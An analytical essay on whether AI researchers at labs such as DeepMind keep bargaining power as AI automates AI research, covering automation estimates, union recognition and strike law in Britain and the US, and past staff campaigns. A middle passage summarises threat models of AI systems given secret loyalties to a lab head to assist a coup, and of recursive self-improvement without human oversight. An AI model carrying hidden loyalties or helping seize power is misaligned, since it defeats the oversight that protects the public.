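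The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the result on trust. On the other hand, Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

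Outsiders may also underestimate what labs can do with their own systems. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says labs have stronger models than the ones they release and run them with roughly 10,000 times more computing power than an ordinary user has.

Anthropic's leaders say that people are still necessary. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. Amodei writes that AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that labs must avoid recursive self-improvement "without human oversight" because of uncertainty about alignment. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so this reflects what the company thinks it should do as well as a technical judgement.

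### An example of partial and full automation

Suppose a piece of research takes ten hours, and AI can do eight hours of that work in almost no time. A researcher can then finish five pieces in the time one used to take. In general, if AI does a share s of the work, output per human hour rises by a factor of 1/(1−s).

At s = 0.8, a researcher who refuses to work for an hour reduces the lab's output by five times as much as before. The loss is ten times as large at s = 0.9 and a hundred times as large at s = 0.99. At s = 1 the lab needs no human hours, so withholding one does not reduce output. On this simple account, staff leverage keeps growing until automation is complete, and then disappears.

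Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives an estimate that would put Anthropic at about s = 0.9. The reasoning starts from METR's finding that progress has roughly doubled, and has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better methods and from larger training runs. If only the methods have sped up, they must be improving about two to three times as fast as before.
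2. Finding better methods takes labour and also computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speedup in labour has to be the square of the speedup in methods, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speedup has to keep growing. Cotra's guess for the present is about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's guess but isn't strong evidence for it. In 2025, METR found that experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down. The tools are much better now, but people may still misjudge their own speed.

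If Cotra is right, an Anthropic researcher who stops for a day withholds work that used to take ten days. Cotra also thinks Anthropic probably could not have achieved this speedup by hiring any number of people.

Automation also weakens strikers by reducing the number of people a lab needs for a given amount of work. Managers, or a minority of staff who refuse to strike, might be able to do it all. But this effect is easy to exaggerate. If 80% of researchers strike, the remaining 20% will produce about a fifth of the lab's usual output, with or without AI. That fifth may equal everything the lab produced before it had AI, but the lab would still fall behind rivals that have AI too.

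A small group can cover a strike much better if something other than labour limits the research. Computing power is the obvious candidate, since researchers have to test their ideas. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, who can each produce one unit of work a week without AI, and enough chips to test 2,500 units a week. These figures are invented.

| Share of work AI does | Units per researcher | Researchers the lab needs to keep its chips busy | Strike that would slow research |
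|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | All 1,000 | Any |
| 0.5 | 2 | All 1,000 | Any |
| 0.8 | 5 | 500 | More than 50% of researchers |
| 0.9 | 10 | 250 | More than 75% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 25 | More than 97.5% |
| 1 | No limit | None | None |

One researcher acting alone has the most leverage when AI does 60% of the work, because 1,000 people are then just enough to keep the chips in full use. Above 60%, colleagues can cover for anyone who leaves. The staff as a whole can still stop the research until AI does all of it, but almost everyone has to take part. When AI does 99% of the work, 25 managers could run the lab through a strike.

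The example assumes that researchers are interchangeable, but managers who do not know a system well could not simply take it over. Taking over may get easier as AI does more of the work, because the agents will leave code and records that managers can read or ask another agent to explain.

### How far computing power can replace researchers

The example has sharp limits because it assumes that chips and labour cannot replace each other. If they can, a lab can respond to a strike by running more experiments with fewer people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a company changes its mix of two inputs when their relative cost changes by 1%. At an elasticity of zero, the company needs both inputs in fixed proportions, and at an elasticity well above 1, it can easily replace one with the other.

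Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity for AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They got 2.58 with one method and −0.10 with another. A negative elasticity makes no sense in their model, so the second result is effectively zero.

One of the two methods counts all the computing power a lab has for research. The other counts how many experiments near the size of a leading model the lab could run, which has grown much more slowly because the models have grown too. Which method is better depends on how much researchers can learn from small models. Good researchers can manage with fewer chips if small experiments show which ideas work, but not if ideas have to be tried at full size. Ten years of data from four labs is too little to settle this.

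Later work mostly assumes a value for the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Cotra gives labour and compute equal weight. Formulas of this kind, which economists call Cobb–Douglas, fix the elasticity at exactly 1.

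The next table shows how much research a lab would lose in a strike at each elasticity. It assumes that labour and computing power matter equally at the start, that neither is in surplus, and that the lab cannot get more chips in time.

| Elasticity | Half the researchers stop | Nine in ten stop | Everyone stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 27% | 54% | 68% |
| 1 | 29% | 68% | 100% |
| 0 | 50% | 90% | 100% |

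A strike by half the researchers would substantially reduce research in every case. The estimates differ most when nine in ten stop work. The estimated 68% loss from a strike by everyone is hard to believe, because it implies that a lab could still do nearly a third of its research with chips and nobody to design the experiments. Whitfill and Wu's data come from labs that always had plenty of researchers, so they are weak evidence about a lab with none.

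A lab with time to prepare for a strike could buy more chips to make up for the lost labour. To keep up its pace after losing half its research labour, a lab in Greenblatt's model would need about 2.3 times as much computing power for experiments. That would be very expensive at current prices, so buying chips is a poor way to withstand a large strike. AI that does the researchers' own work threatens their leverage much more.

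It therefore matters how much of Anthropic's acceleration AI has caused. Tadepalli argues that the share is below 50%, not METR's 80%. Lorica reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument is about compute for experiments. If AI made researchers faster, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments, because untested ideas are worth little. The additional experiments would then explain part of the acceleration.

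The difference matters a lot for staff. Suppose methods are improving 2.5 times as fast as before, the middle of Cotra's range. In Greenblatt's model, researchers would have to be about 5.3 times as productive if computing power for experiments had kept growing at its old rate, but only 2.5 times as productive if it had grown in line with their productivity. By the 1/(1−s) formula, AI would be doing about 80% of their work in the first case and 60% in the second. Tadepalli's argument therefore suggests that full automation is further away than Cotra's estimate implies. An independent year-by-year count of Anthropic's computing power for experiments would help a lot to resolve the dispute.

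### Forecasts for full automation

The forecasts have become earlier since METR's report, and several now point to 2027.

- In January 2026 Amodei thought AI might be only one to two years from autonomously building its next generation, which would mean between January 2027 and January 2028.
- In November Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data. Todd concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that near-full automation was plausible by the end of that year.
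- Mowshowitz wrote in the same month that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.
- Cotra went further. If the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year.

These forecasts are less independent than they look, since the three from November all rely heavily on data from one company. The forecasters, who call their own forecasts naive, assume that a trend about a year old, measured mostly on tasks with clear answers, will also hold for work that includes judging which questions are worth asking. METR's November results suggest that AI is still weak at such judgement. But METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. People who predicted slow progress also have a poor recent record. Full automation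 by the end of 2027 seems a real possibility, but the evidence is too thin to plan on that date alone.

Labs might also choose to slow down. Amodei proposes a law that would stop a lab from using a much stronger new model to improve later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days as a first step. During such a wait, the company would have to do its research with its staff and older models, so it would need people for longer.

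Waiting would not prolong staff bargaining power by much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a wait of 14 days would delay it by about two weeks. Both delays are median estimates with wide ranges.

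Lifland's model also supports Lovely's view that lab researchers will lose their leverage before most other people do. In the model, AI that can fully automate AI research arrives before AI that can do nearly all white-collar work, though the gap may be short.

Anthropic has also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, which gives some idea of what a strike might achieve. In a passage that Lotz quotes, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. A strike that delayed one large training run could therefore erase much of a lab's lead over its rivals while hardly slowing the technology. That might be enough leverage for staff who want to change a military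 contract, but staff who want to slow automation would have to stop the research itself.

### Power that comes from being needed

Lovely's argument about lab staff is one case of a broader theory that people have power over institutions partly because institutions need them. Governments need soldiers and taxpayers, and companies need workers. If AI can replace these people, they lose the power to refuse.

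The theory already applies inside the labs. Amodei tells recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that those companies then take more interest in the practice "almost without fail". Amodei has an obvious motive to believe that Anthropic improves its rivals, but the mechanism is plausible, and it gives staff influence without a union or a strike. It would stop working once labs no longer needed recruits.

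*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) applies the theory to seizures of power. People who try to take over a country have usually needed many helpers, some of whom could refuse or warn the public. AI systems loyal to one leader could replace those helpers. The head of a lab might be especially well placed to seize power, because the lab would have the strongest systems first and could give them secret loyalties that outsiders would find hard to detect. Lab staff are a check on this as long as the head of the lab needs them to build and run those systems.

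One reply is that AI systems could refuse in place of staff. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar themselves want labs to train models not to help with coups, and to let outsiders test the models for hidden loyalties. This might work, but somebody has to train the models and make sure nobody removes the safeguard later. Lab staff could do a lot to establish that safeguard while companies still depend on them. A second reply is that armies are harder to automate than research because they need machines that can move and fight, so a country might be safe from a coup by AI for years after lab staff had lost their leverage.

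In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) compare AI with oil. Governments that live off oil revenue often neglect their citizens because they do not need their taxes. Drago and Laine fear that governments and companies will treat everyone this way when most income comes from AI. They expect companies to automate from the bottom up, first hiring fewer junior staff and replacing senior staff last. If labs follow this pattern, senior researchers will keep their leverage longest. Many ordinary union members would then lose their bargaining power well before full automation.

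Norway, the standard counterexample, has a great deal of oil and still looks after its citizens, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. This is encouraging for people in general, since it suggests that being needed isn't the only source of power. For lab staff, it mostly suggests urgency, because they have few institutions of their own inside the companies and would have to build them before the companies stopped needing their labour.

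*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025), describes how humans could lose power without anyone planning it. Each company and government adopts AI because its competitors do, and each step may look sensible. Over time the economy, the state and culture depend less on human participation, so there is less pressure on them to serve human interests. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these changes reinforce each other. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence politics, which makes it harder for voters to regulate them.

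The most obvious objection is that people would still have votes and property. Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote, which shows that people can keep political power without labour. This is only a partial answer, because most other adults in those democracies work and expect to retire one day. Nobody has yet seen how a democracy treats its voters when it needs almost none of them to work.

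Lab staff are in a weaker position than voters because they do not elect their executives, and their influence over a contract comes mainly from their labour. So even if the theory is too pessimistic about society as a whole, it may be about right for them. The exception would be a rule requiring human approval. Kaplan's insistence on human oversight could keep some people indispensable after AI could do all the research. But a lab might need only a few overseers, and its executives would presumably choose people they trusted.

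### Whether staff power is near its peak

Lovely wrote in May 2026 that staff power was near its peak, but he had little evidence for the timing. The evidence since then mostly supports him, at least for researchers acting together. If AI already does 60% to 90% of the research work at a leading lab, researchers' labour is worth more per hour than ever, but it could lose most of that value by the end of 2027 if Todd's forecast is right. That would give the DeepMind unions about 20 months from their first letter, and almost seven had passed by 1 December without a ballot.

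Individual researchers' bargaining power may already be past its peak. Once computing power limits what a lab can do, colleagues with AI can cover for one person who leaves. The labs' willingness to pay very large sums for a few people suggests that the best researchers have not become this easy to replace, but many of the others may well have.

Lovely's prediction could also be premature. If AI remains poor at choosing research directions, labs will still need people to do that, and AI will multiply the value of each good choice. Staff leverage would then keep growing for years, but fewer people would hold it.

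Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how much of their research AI performs. This would be useful, but it could not show by itself when automation had begun to weaken staff power. A rise from 80% to 90% might mean that each researcher had become twice as valuable, or that the lab could now manage with half as many. The pretraining loss that Kaplan discusses, a measure of how well a model compresses text before its later training, would help even less, because it tracks how good the models are regardless of who improved them.

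A better indicator would be how much research slows down when people are away. Labs could compare an ordinary week with Christmas week, counting useful results rather than lines of code. If the pace hardly fell with most researchers on holiday, a strike of the same length would not worry management. One week would be too short to show whether people were still setting the direction, so the comparison should also cover longer absences, such as when several senior members leave a team and are not replaced. Anthropic says outside evaluators will monitor its measures, and those evaluators could ask for this one too.

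## What the law lets a union bargain and strike over

The CWU and Unite can force Google to bargain with them, but only over pay, hours and holiday. They can negotiate about the Pentagon only if Google agrees, and British law makes it very difficult to call a strike to get that agreement. The legal route is also slow, and staff may have only until the end of 2027 before AI can do their research.

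### From the request to the CAC

The CAC explains the procedure in its guidance, *Statutory Recognition*. A union first writes to the employer, naming the group of staff it wants to represent, and the employer has ten working days to answer. If the employer refuses outright or ignores the letter, the union can apply to the CAC. If it refuses but offers to talk, as Google did, the two sides have another 20 working days to negotiate, which they can extend by agreement (Reuters, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026).

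The unions had little choice but to accept Google's offer of talks through Acas, because a union that rejects such a proposal, or does not answer it within ten working days, cannot apply to the CAC. The 20 days ended on 17 June by the guidance's count, so the unions could have applied the next day unless they had agreed to keep talking.

Steinhorn does not say whether they applied. An imminent ballot of the whole office suggests that they did and that the CAC accepted the application, though an employer can also agree to a ballot privately. CAC cases take about 22 weeks on average, according to A&O Shearman's *Lowering the bar*, so a case of that length that began on 18 June would have ended around 19 November.

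Before it accepts an application, the CAC checks that at least 10% of the proposed bargaining unit belong to the union. For a unit of 1,200, that means 120 members. Two unions that apply together must also show that they will cooperate. Once the CAC has accepted the application, a union that withdraws cannot apply again for substantially the same group for three years.

That rule could matter here because the CWU and Unite had already made an application over Google UK Limited, the subject of the Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025). The earlier application would block a new one only if the CAC had accepted it and it covered substantially the same staff. The unions presumably thought they were not blocked, since they threatened Google with the legal route in May.

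### Who belongs to the bargaining unit

If the two sides cannot agree on the bargaining unit within 20 working days, the CAC decides. It starts with the union's proposal and looks for an alternative only if it finds that proposal inappropriate. Above all, the unit must be compatible with effective management. The CAC also considers where people work, what they have in common and whether the unit would be too small or fragmented.

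Google has more than 7,000 staff in Britain, according to Stan. If it persuaded the CAC that DeepMind could not sensibly bargain separately from the rest of the company, the unions would need 700 members, and most of the voters would work outside DeepMind. A single research organisation in London seems fairly easy to defend as a bargaining unit, but Google could point out that most of its products now use DeepMind's models.

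A dispute over senior staff is more likely. The CWU's technology branch already has one at the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia. Safeguard, the company that formally employs the foundation's British staff, wants to exclude managers, lawyers and human resources staff because of possible conflicts of interest, while the union wants everyone included. According to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026), the union requested recognition on 24 June and applied to the CAC on 6 August. The CAC scheduled a hearing for 29 October and expected to decide by 20 November. Settling who was in the unit would therefore take almost five months, at an employer much smaller than Google.

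At DeepMind, a similar exclusion could remove researchers who lead teams, and with them much of the unit's leverage.

A new safeguard against employers who hire during a dispute covers applications received from 30 October 2026. Only people who were in the bargaining unit on the day of the application count towards the membership tests or vote in the ballot. In 2023 the GMB union withdrew an application at Amazon's warehouse in Coventry and accused the company of hiring more than 1,000 people to dilute its membership. DeepMind hires quickly, so new recruits could affect the numbers there even if Google did not intend this.

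### The ballot and the old 40% rule

If more than half the unit (at least 601 people out of 1,200) are already union members, the CAC normally grants recognition without a ballot. It must still hold one if it thinks a ballot would be good for industrial relations, or has credible evidence that a significant number of members do not want the union to bargain for them. An independent person runs the vote, usually within 20 working days of being appointed, and the union and employer split the cost.

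The Employment Rights Act 2025 made it much easier for a union to win recognition. Before 6 April 2026, a union had to show at the start that most of the unit was likely to support recognition, perhaps with a petition. It then needed a majority of the votes cast, and the votes in favour had to come from at least 40% of everyone in the unit. In *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), the CAC confirms that the initial test of support and the 40% threshold have both gone. The DeepMind unions first wrote to Google a month after the change, so the old rules do not apply to them.

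The table shows the effect of the 40% rule on a unit of 1,200.

| Turnout | Votes cast | Yes votes needed now | Yes votes needed under the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 360 | 181 | 480 (impossible) |
| 40% | 480 | 241 | 480 (every vote) |
| 50% | 600 | 301 | 480 (80% of votes) |
| 60% | 720 | 361 | 480 (67% of votes) |
| 80% | 960 | 481 | 481 (just over half) |

At a 50% turnout, which the organisers hope to beat, they would need 301 votes, about a quarter of the office. Under the old rule, not voting often helped the employer as much as voting no. That is no longer true, so Google has to persuade people to vote against the union.

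A union that wins with 301 votes has the same legal rights as one that wins with 900. But Google would probably take a strike threat from the 301-vote union less seriously, knowing that three quarters of the office had not voted for it.

The Act also lets the government cut the 10% membership test to as little as 2%, which would be 24 people at DeepMind. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that 10% remains in force until ministers make new regulations.

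If the unions lose the ballot, they cannot apply again for three years, so a defeat in January 2027 would prevent a new application until 2030. The organisers have to weigh that risk against the disadvantages of waiting for more members.

### Prospect and the right of access

Unions have also had a right to request access to workplaces since 30 October, whether or not the employer recognises them. If the employer does not respond or the two sides cannot agree, the CAC can set the terms, and an employer that keeps refusing risks a fine of up to £500,000.

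Google settled with Prospect within days. Kelly (2026), in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*, reports that the union may contact staff online as well as in the offices. Google said it had made the agreement "to comply with the new UK workplace legislation", and stressed its existing work with internal employee groups. Meta had signed a similar agreement with Prospect, covering about 5,000 people, in September, before the right came into force.

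Prospect could be a rival to the DeepMind organisers. The CAC cannot normally accept an application if the employer already recognises another independent union for even one worker in the proposed unit. In 2005 the Court of Appeal upheld this rule against the National Union of Journalists, which wanted recognition for sports journalists at Mirror Group Newspapers. The company had already recognised a smaller union with at most one member among those journalists.

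Google could shut out the CWU and Unite by voluntarily recognising Prospect for all its British staff before the CAC had accepted an application from the two unions. There is no sign that Google plans to do this, and recognising any union would be a large step for it. But if it had to deal with a union, it might well prefer one whose campaign was not about the Pentagon.

Stan writes that Prospect wants recognition so it can have a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI. Recognition imposed by the CAC would not give Prospect a right to negotiate over AI in general. It would need Google's agreement for that, as the DeepMind unions do.

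### What recognition would make Google discuss

Once the CAC has declared a union recognised, the two sides have 30 working days to agree how they will bargain, and usually another 20 with the CAC's help. If they still disagree, the CAC imposes a procedure. A court can enforce it, and an employer that defied the court would be in contempt. But the procedure only obliges the two sides to meet and negotiate, so Google could follow it and still reject every proposal.

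A union with compulsory recognition can negotiate over pay, hours and holiday entitlement, according to the government's guide for employers, *Ballot on union recognition*. Old Square Chambers, a group of barristers, explains that the union can negotiate over other matters only if the employer agrees. DeepMind's managers have reportedly told staff that they may bargain only over subjects like these. The managers are right that the law can't force Google to negotiate more widely, but they would be wrong if they meant that wider negotiations were illegal. Google may choose to bargain over its military contracts at any time.

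Judges have read the three subjects fairly broadly. In 2017 the Court of Appeal decided that the airline Jet2 had to negotiate with its pilots' union over rostering, even where the arrangements were not part of the pilots' contracts. But rosters determine when pilots work, and a court seems unlikely to treat a company's choice of customer as a question of hours.

A recognised union can also demand information it needs for bargaining, which might appeal to staff who complain that Google hid the Pentagon negotiations from them. But this right would not get the unions a copy of the Pentagon contract, because it covers only the subjects on which the employer recognises the union, and employers may withhold information if releasing it would harm national security.

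### The demands one at a time

The unions cannot compel Google to negotiate over its Israeli and American military contracts or a new weapons pledge. Google could agree to limits voluntarily, but under the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, courts treat a collective agreement as unenforceable unless it is in writing and states that the parties intend it to be legally binding. Without that statement, Google could abandon a pledge the unions won about as easily as it dropped its earlier pledge in 2025.

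**An independent ethics body** also depends on Google's consent. Regulations from 2004 give staff another legal route to some information about the business. If at least 2% of employees ask, a large employer has to negotiate arrangements for informing and consulting them. If the two sides can't agree, default rules require the employer to tell representatives how its activities are likely to develop, and to consult them on substantial changes in how people work. Google could still withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the business. A consultation body of this kind could not stop a project, but staff could create one without Google's consent.

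The CAC cannot impose **a right to refuse work on moral grounds** either, but this is the easiest of the ethical demands to express as a term of employment, because it concerns what Google can tell an employee to do. If Google and the union agreed on it, they could write it into each employee's contract. An engineer could then enforce it in court without the union, and Google could not lawfully remove it without that engineer's agreement.

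Parts of the demand for assurances about automation already fall within compulsory bargaining, because extra work may mean longer hours and AI tools may affect pay. A recognised union also has a right to consultation on training. If Google proposed at least 20 redundancies at one establishment within 90 days, it would have to consult the union about avoiding or reducing them, but could still go ahead afterwards. Only a voluntary agreement could stop the company from replacing researchers with AI, although the unions could lawfully strike to get one.

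### When British law protects a strike

A British employee who strikes normally breaks their contract. A union that calls a strike encourages that breach, and without special protection the employer could sue the union. The 1992 Act protects the union if it acts "in contemplation or furtherance of a trade dispute" and follows the rules on ballots and notice.

A trade dispute is one between workers and their own employer that relates "wholly or mainly" to subjects on a list in section 244 of the Act. The list includes:

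- terms and conditions of employment, and physical working conditions;
- hiring, dismissal and suspension;
- the allocation of work or duties between workers;
- discipline, union membership and facilities for union officials;
- arrangements for negotiating over any of these, including recognition.

A union can lawfully strike over much more than pay, hours and holiday, and it does not need recognition first. The CWU and Unite could therefore call a lawful strike to make Google recognise them. They could also strike over subjects that the CAC has no power to make Google bargain about.

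The union has to ballot the members it wants to call out, and a majority of those voting must agree. It must tell the employer about the ballot at least a week before voting opens, and then give ten days' notice of any action. The Employment Rights Act reduced the notice period for action from 14 days and doubled the time a successful ballot remains valid to a year. The Act also repeals the rule that at least half of those entitled to vote must do so, but the rule still applies until ministers bring the repeal into force. Employees who take part in a lawful, official strike lose pay, but dismissing them for it is automatically unfair. That protection used to end after 12 weeks in most cases and now has no time limit.

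Ten days is long enough for Google to ask a judge to stop the strike. Employers usually care more about stopping a strike than about damages, which the law limits to £1 million in most claims against unions as large as the CWU or Unite. The judge would have to decide quickly whether the union was likely to show that it had a genuine trade dispute.

### A strike over Google's customers

The closest precedent is *BBC v Hearn*. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal decided that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that it might have become one if the union had first asked for a contract term saying its members did not have to work on broadcasts to South Africa.

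DeepMind's unions could follow that suggestion almost exactly by demanding a contractual right to refuse military work. But in the later *Universe Tankships* case of 1982, Lord Cross said that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into one about employment terms just by insisting that the employer put the demand into its contracts.

The words "wholly or mainly" are a further obstacle. In 1983 the Post Office Engineering Union, a predecessor of the CWU, told its members not to connect Mercury, a new competitor, to British Telecom's network. It argued that competition threatened their jobs. The Court of Appeal accepted that members feared for their jobs but thought the dispute was mainly about the government's policy of opening the industry to competition. The union also weakened its case by not trying to use its existing job security agreement with the company.

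Teachers' unions have done better. In 1993 NASUWT called a boycott of national curriculum tests, and the Court of Appeal accepted that the dispute was mainly about workload even though many teachers also disliked the policy. In 2003 the House of Lords decided that teachers who refused to teach a disruptive pupil had a trade dispute, because they were disputing what their employer could require them to do. That ruling helps an engineer who refuses to work on a targeting system.

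These cases suggest that a strike to make Google cancel the Pentagon contract would almost certainly be unprotected. A strike over the Israeli contracts would face the same problem. The Act allows disputes about events abroad only if the outcome is likely to affect the strikers in Britain on a matter the Act lists.

A strike for a right of refusal would have a reasonable chance of being lawful if the unions asked for that right seriously, negotiated over its details and were willing to settle for it. Google's lawyers would cite the unions' own publicity, which gives military use of AI as the main reason for the campaign. An organiser who wants a lawful strike would have to change the emphasis of that publicity well before the ballot.

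Even if such a strike succeeded, Google could keep the Pentagon as a customer. Six weeks without Gemini researchers would cost Google the same amount whatever they were striking for, but the company could end the dispute by granting the right of refusal. A strike over automation or recognition has the same limitation. The unions could hope that Google would offer more to avoid further trouble, but they could not openly make cancellation of the contract their main condition.

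A union at DeepMind also could not lawfully call out staff at OpenAI or Anthropic in London to support it. British law bans secondary action, meaning a strike against an employer that is not a party to the dispute. A union at each lab would need a dispute with that lab, which makes it harder to stop a rival from taking a contract that Google gives up.

### Why a hidden research strike would be unprotected

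A union could not lawfully organise the hidden research strikes that staff have discussed, because it would have to hold a ballot and tell Google in advance.

Staff could try holding back good ideas without the union's backing, but employees dismissed for taking part in unofficial action generally cannot claim unfair dismissal, which is the main protection the law offers strikers. Google would struggle to prove that a researcher had deliberately held back a good idea, since most research ideas fail anyway, though messages between the participants would make this much easier.

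Employees who do only the minimum can still breach their contracts. In *Ticehurst v British Telecommunications* (1992), a manager joined a campaign to withdraw goodwill. The Court of Appeal decided that an employee with discretion over how to do the job breaks the contract by using that discretion to disrupt the employer. Researchers have far more discretion than most employees, because they often choose which experiments to run.

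The unions could call an open research strike after a ballot and proper notice, provided it concerned a genuine trade dispute. Google could then refuse to accept partial work and withhold all pay from the participants. Courts allowed a London council to do this in the 1980s to an officer who had done all of his job except answer councillors' enquiries. An open research strike might therefore cost staff as much pay as a full one.

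### Bargaining and strikes under American law

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 covers staff at DeepMind's California offices and requires employers to bargain with a certified union over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". This range of subjects is broader than the CAC can impose. In *Borg-Warner* (1958), the Supreme Court separated these mandatory subjects from permissive ones, which either side may raise but neither may insist on. A union that strikes to force agreement on a permissive subject breaks the law.

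Under *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), an employer would probably not have to bargain over whether to take a military contract. The company in that case cleaned and maintained nursing homes in New York. It ended its contract with one home after a disagreement over its fee and dismissed about 35 people who worked there, without negotiating with their newly certified union. The Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that the company had to bargain over the effects of the decision on the workers, but not over the decision itself. The majority thought bargaining over such a decision should be compulsory only if the benefit to labour relations outweighed the burden on the business.

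The employer in that case was choosing which customer to keep, and 35 people lost their jobs as a result. Google's choice to sell to the Pentagon affects its engineers' jobs much less directly. The Court put decisions about advertising, product design and finance even further outside compulsory bargaining because they usually affect employment only indirectly. An American union would therefore struggle to force Google to negotiate over the contract itself or over an ethics body with power to block it.

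An American union would have a better case on the other two demands. Rules about which work an employee can refuse, and what happens to someone who does, look like terms of employment. The case on automation is less certain, because the Court expressly left open, in a footnote, whether employers must bargain over a decision to automate. But they generally have to bargain over the effects, such as severance pay and transfers. On both demands, an American union could probably compel more discussion than a British one with imposed recognition.

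Research strikes would be no better protected in the United States. The National Labor Relations Board has long treated deliberate slowdowns on full pay as unprotected, so employers can dismiss people for them. Employers may also permanently replace workers who strike over economic demands, though they must normally offer the strikers jobs when vacancies arise. This power is worth much less to a lab that cannot find replacements than to a warehouse.

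American law also excludes supervisors, whom it defines as people with authority to use independent judgement in matters such as hiring, assigning or responsibly directing other employees. A company can dismiss supervisors for joining a union. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court held that professors who largely controlled their university's academic policy were managers, whom the law similarly excludes. A lab could argue that senior researchers who set its research agenda are managers too.

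This is a problem for staff whose bargaining power depends on their judgement. If AI takes over coding and experiments while people keep choosing what to study, more of the remaining staff may legally count as managers. Directing AI agents would not by itself make someone a supervisor, since the agents are not employees.

Even staff covered by the Act can wait a long time for a weak remedy. The Board can order an employer to start bargaining and to give illegally dismissed workers back pay, usually minus what they earned elsewhere. The employer can challenge these orders in court. The Board cannot fine an employer for refusing to bargain, and the Supreme Court decided in *H.K. Porter v. NLRB* (1970) that the Board cannot order an employer to accept a contract term.

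Google has already benefited from such delay. In April 2023, YouTube Music workers in Austin, Texas, voted 41 to 0 to unionise. Their formal employer was a contractor, Cognizant, but the Board ruled in January 2024 that Google was a joint employer and had to bargain. Google refused and challenged the ruling. Cognizant's contract ended the following month and the workers lost their jobs. An appeals court later dismissed the case as moot because there was nothing left to bargain over.

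An American union vote can be quick if the employer does not obstruct it. Wiki Workers United started its British campaign before its American one. By early September the American staff had voted overwhelmingly for a union, but the British staff were still waiting for the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) to decide who was in the bargaining unit.

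## What staff pressure has and has not changed

The law gives staff few ways to make a lab negotiate over which customers it serves, so most campaigns have relied on letters, protests and resignations. The table compares eight of these campaigns, and its fourth column shows what the company stood to lose by agreeing.

| Campaign | Main demand | Who took part, and how | Cost of agreeing | Outcome | Effect of staff |
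|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | End a Pentagon contract | About 4,000 signed a petition and about a dozen resigned | $9m, perhaps far more later | Google let the contract lapse | Large |
| Project Nimbus, 2024 | End a contract with Israel | Dozens joined sit-ins | A share of $1.2bn, and a breach of contract | Google kept the contract and fired about 50 people | None visible |
| Microsoft, 2025 | End all work for Israel's military | Petition, protest camp and sit-in | Little, for the part it granted | Microsoft cut off some services to one unit | Moderate, alongside the press |
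| Joint letter, February 2026 | Refuse mass surveillance and autonomous killing | Nearly 1,000 signed at Google and over 100 at OpenAI | Pentagon contracts, and perhaps a blacklisting | Both companies signed classified deals | Slight at most |
| Google letter, April 2026 | Refuse all classified work | More than 600 signed | The same | Google signed a deal | None visible |
| Alex Turner, 2026 | Binding limits on military use | Internal campaign with about 250 signatures, then resignation | The same | Google accepted no binding limits | Perhaps some delay |
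| Sofia Liguori, 2025–26 | End military contracts | Internal campaign, resignation and public criticism | Large for the contracts, tiny for the ban on criticism | Google kept the contracts and relaxed the ban | Large on the ban, none on the contracts |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Government tools for slowing AI | 1,324 had signed by 2 August | Little at the time | Chief executives called for a slowdown in September | Probably small |

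### Project Maven and what came after

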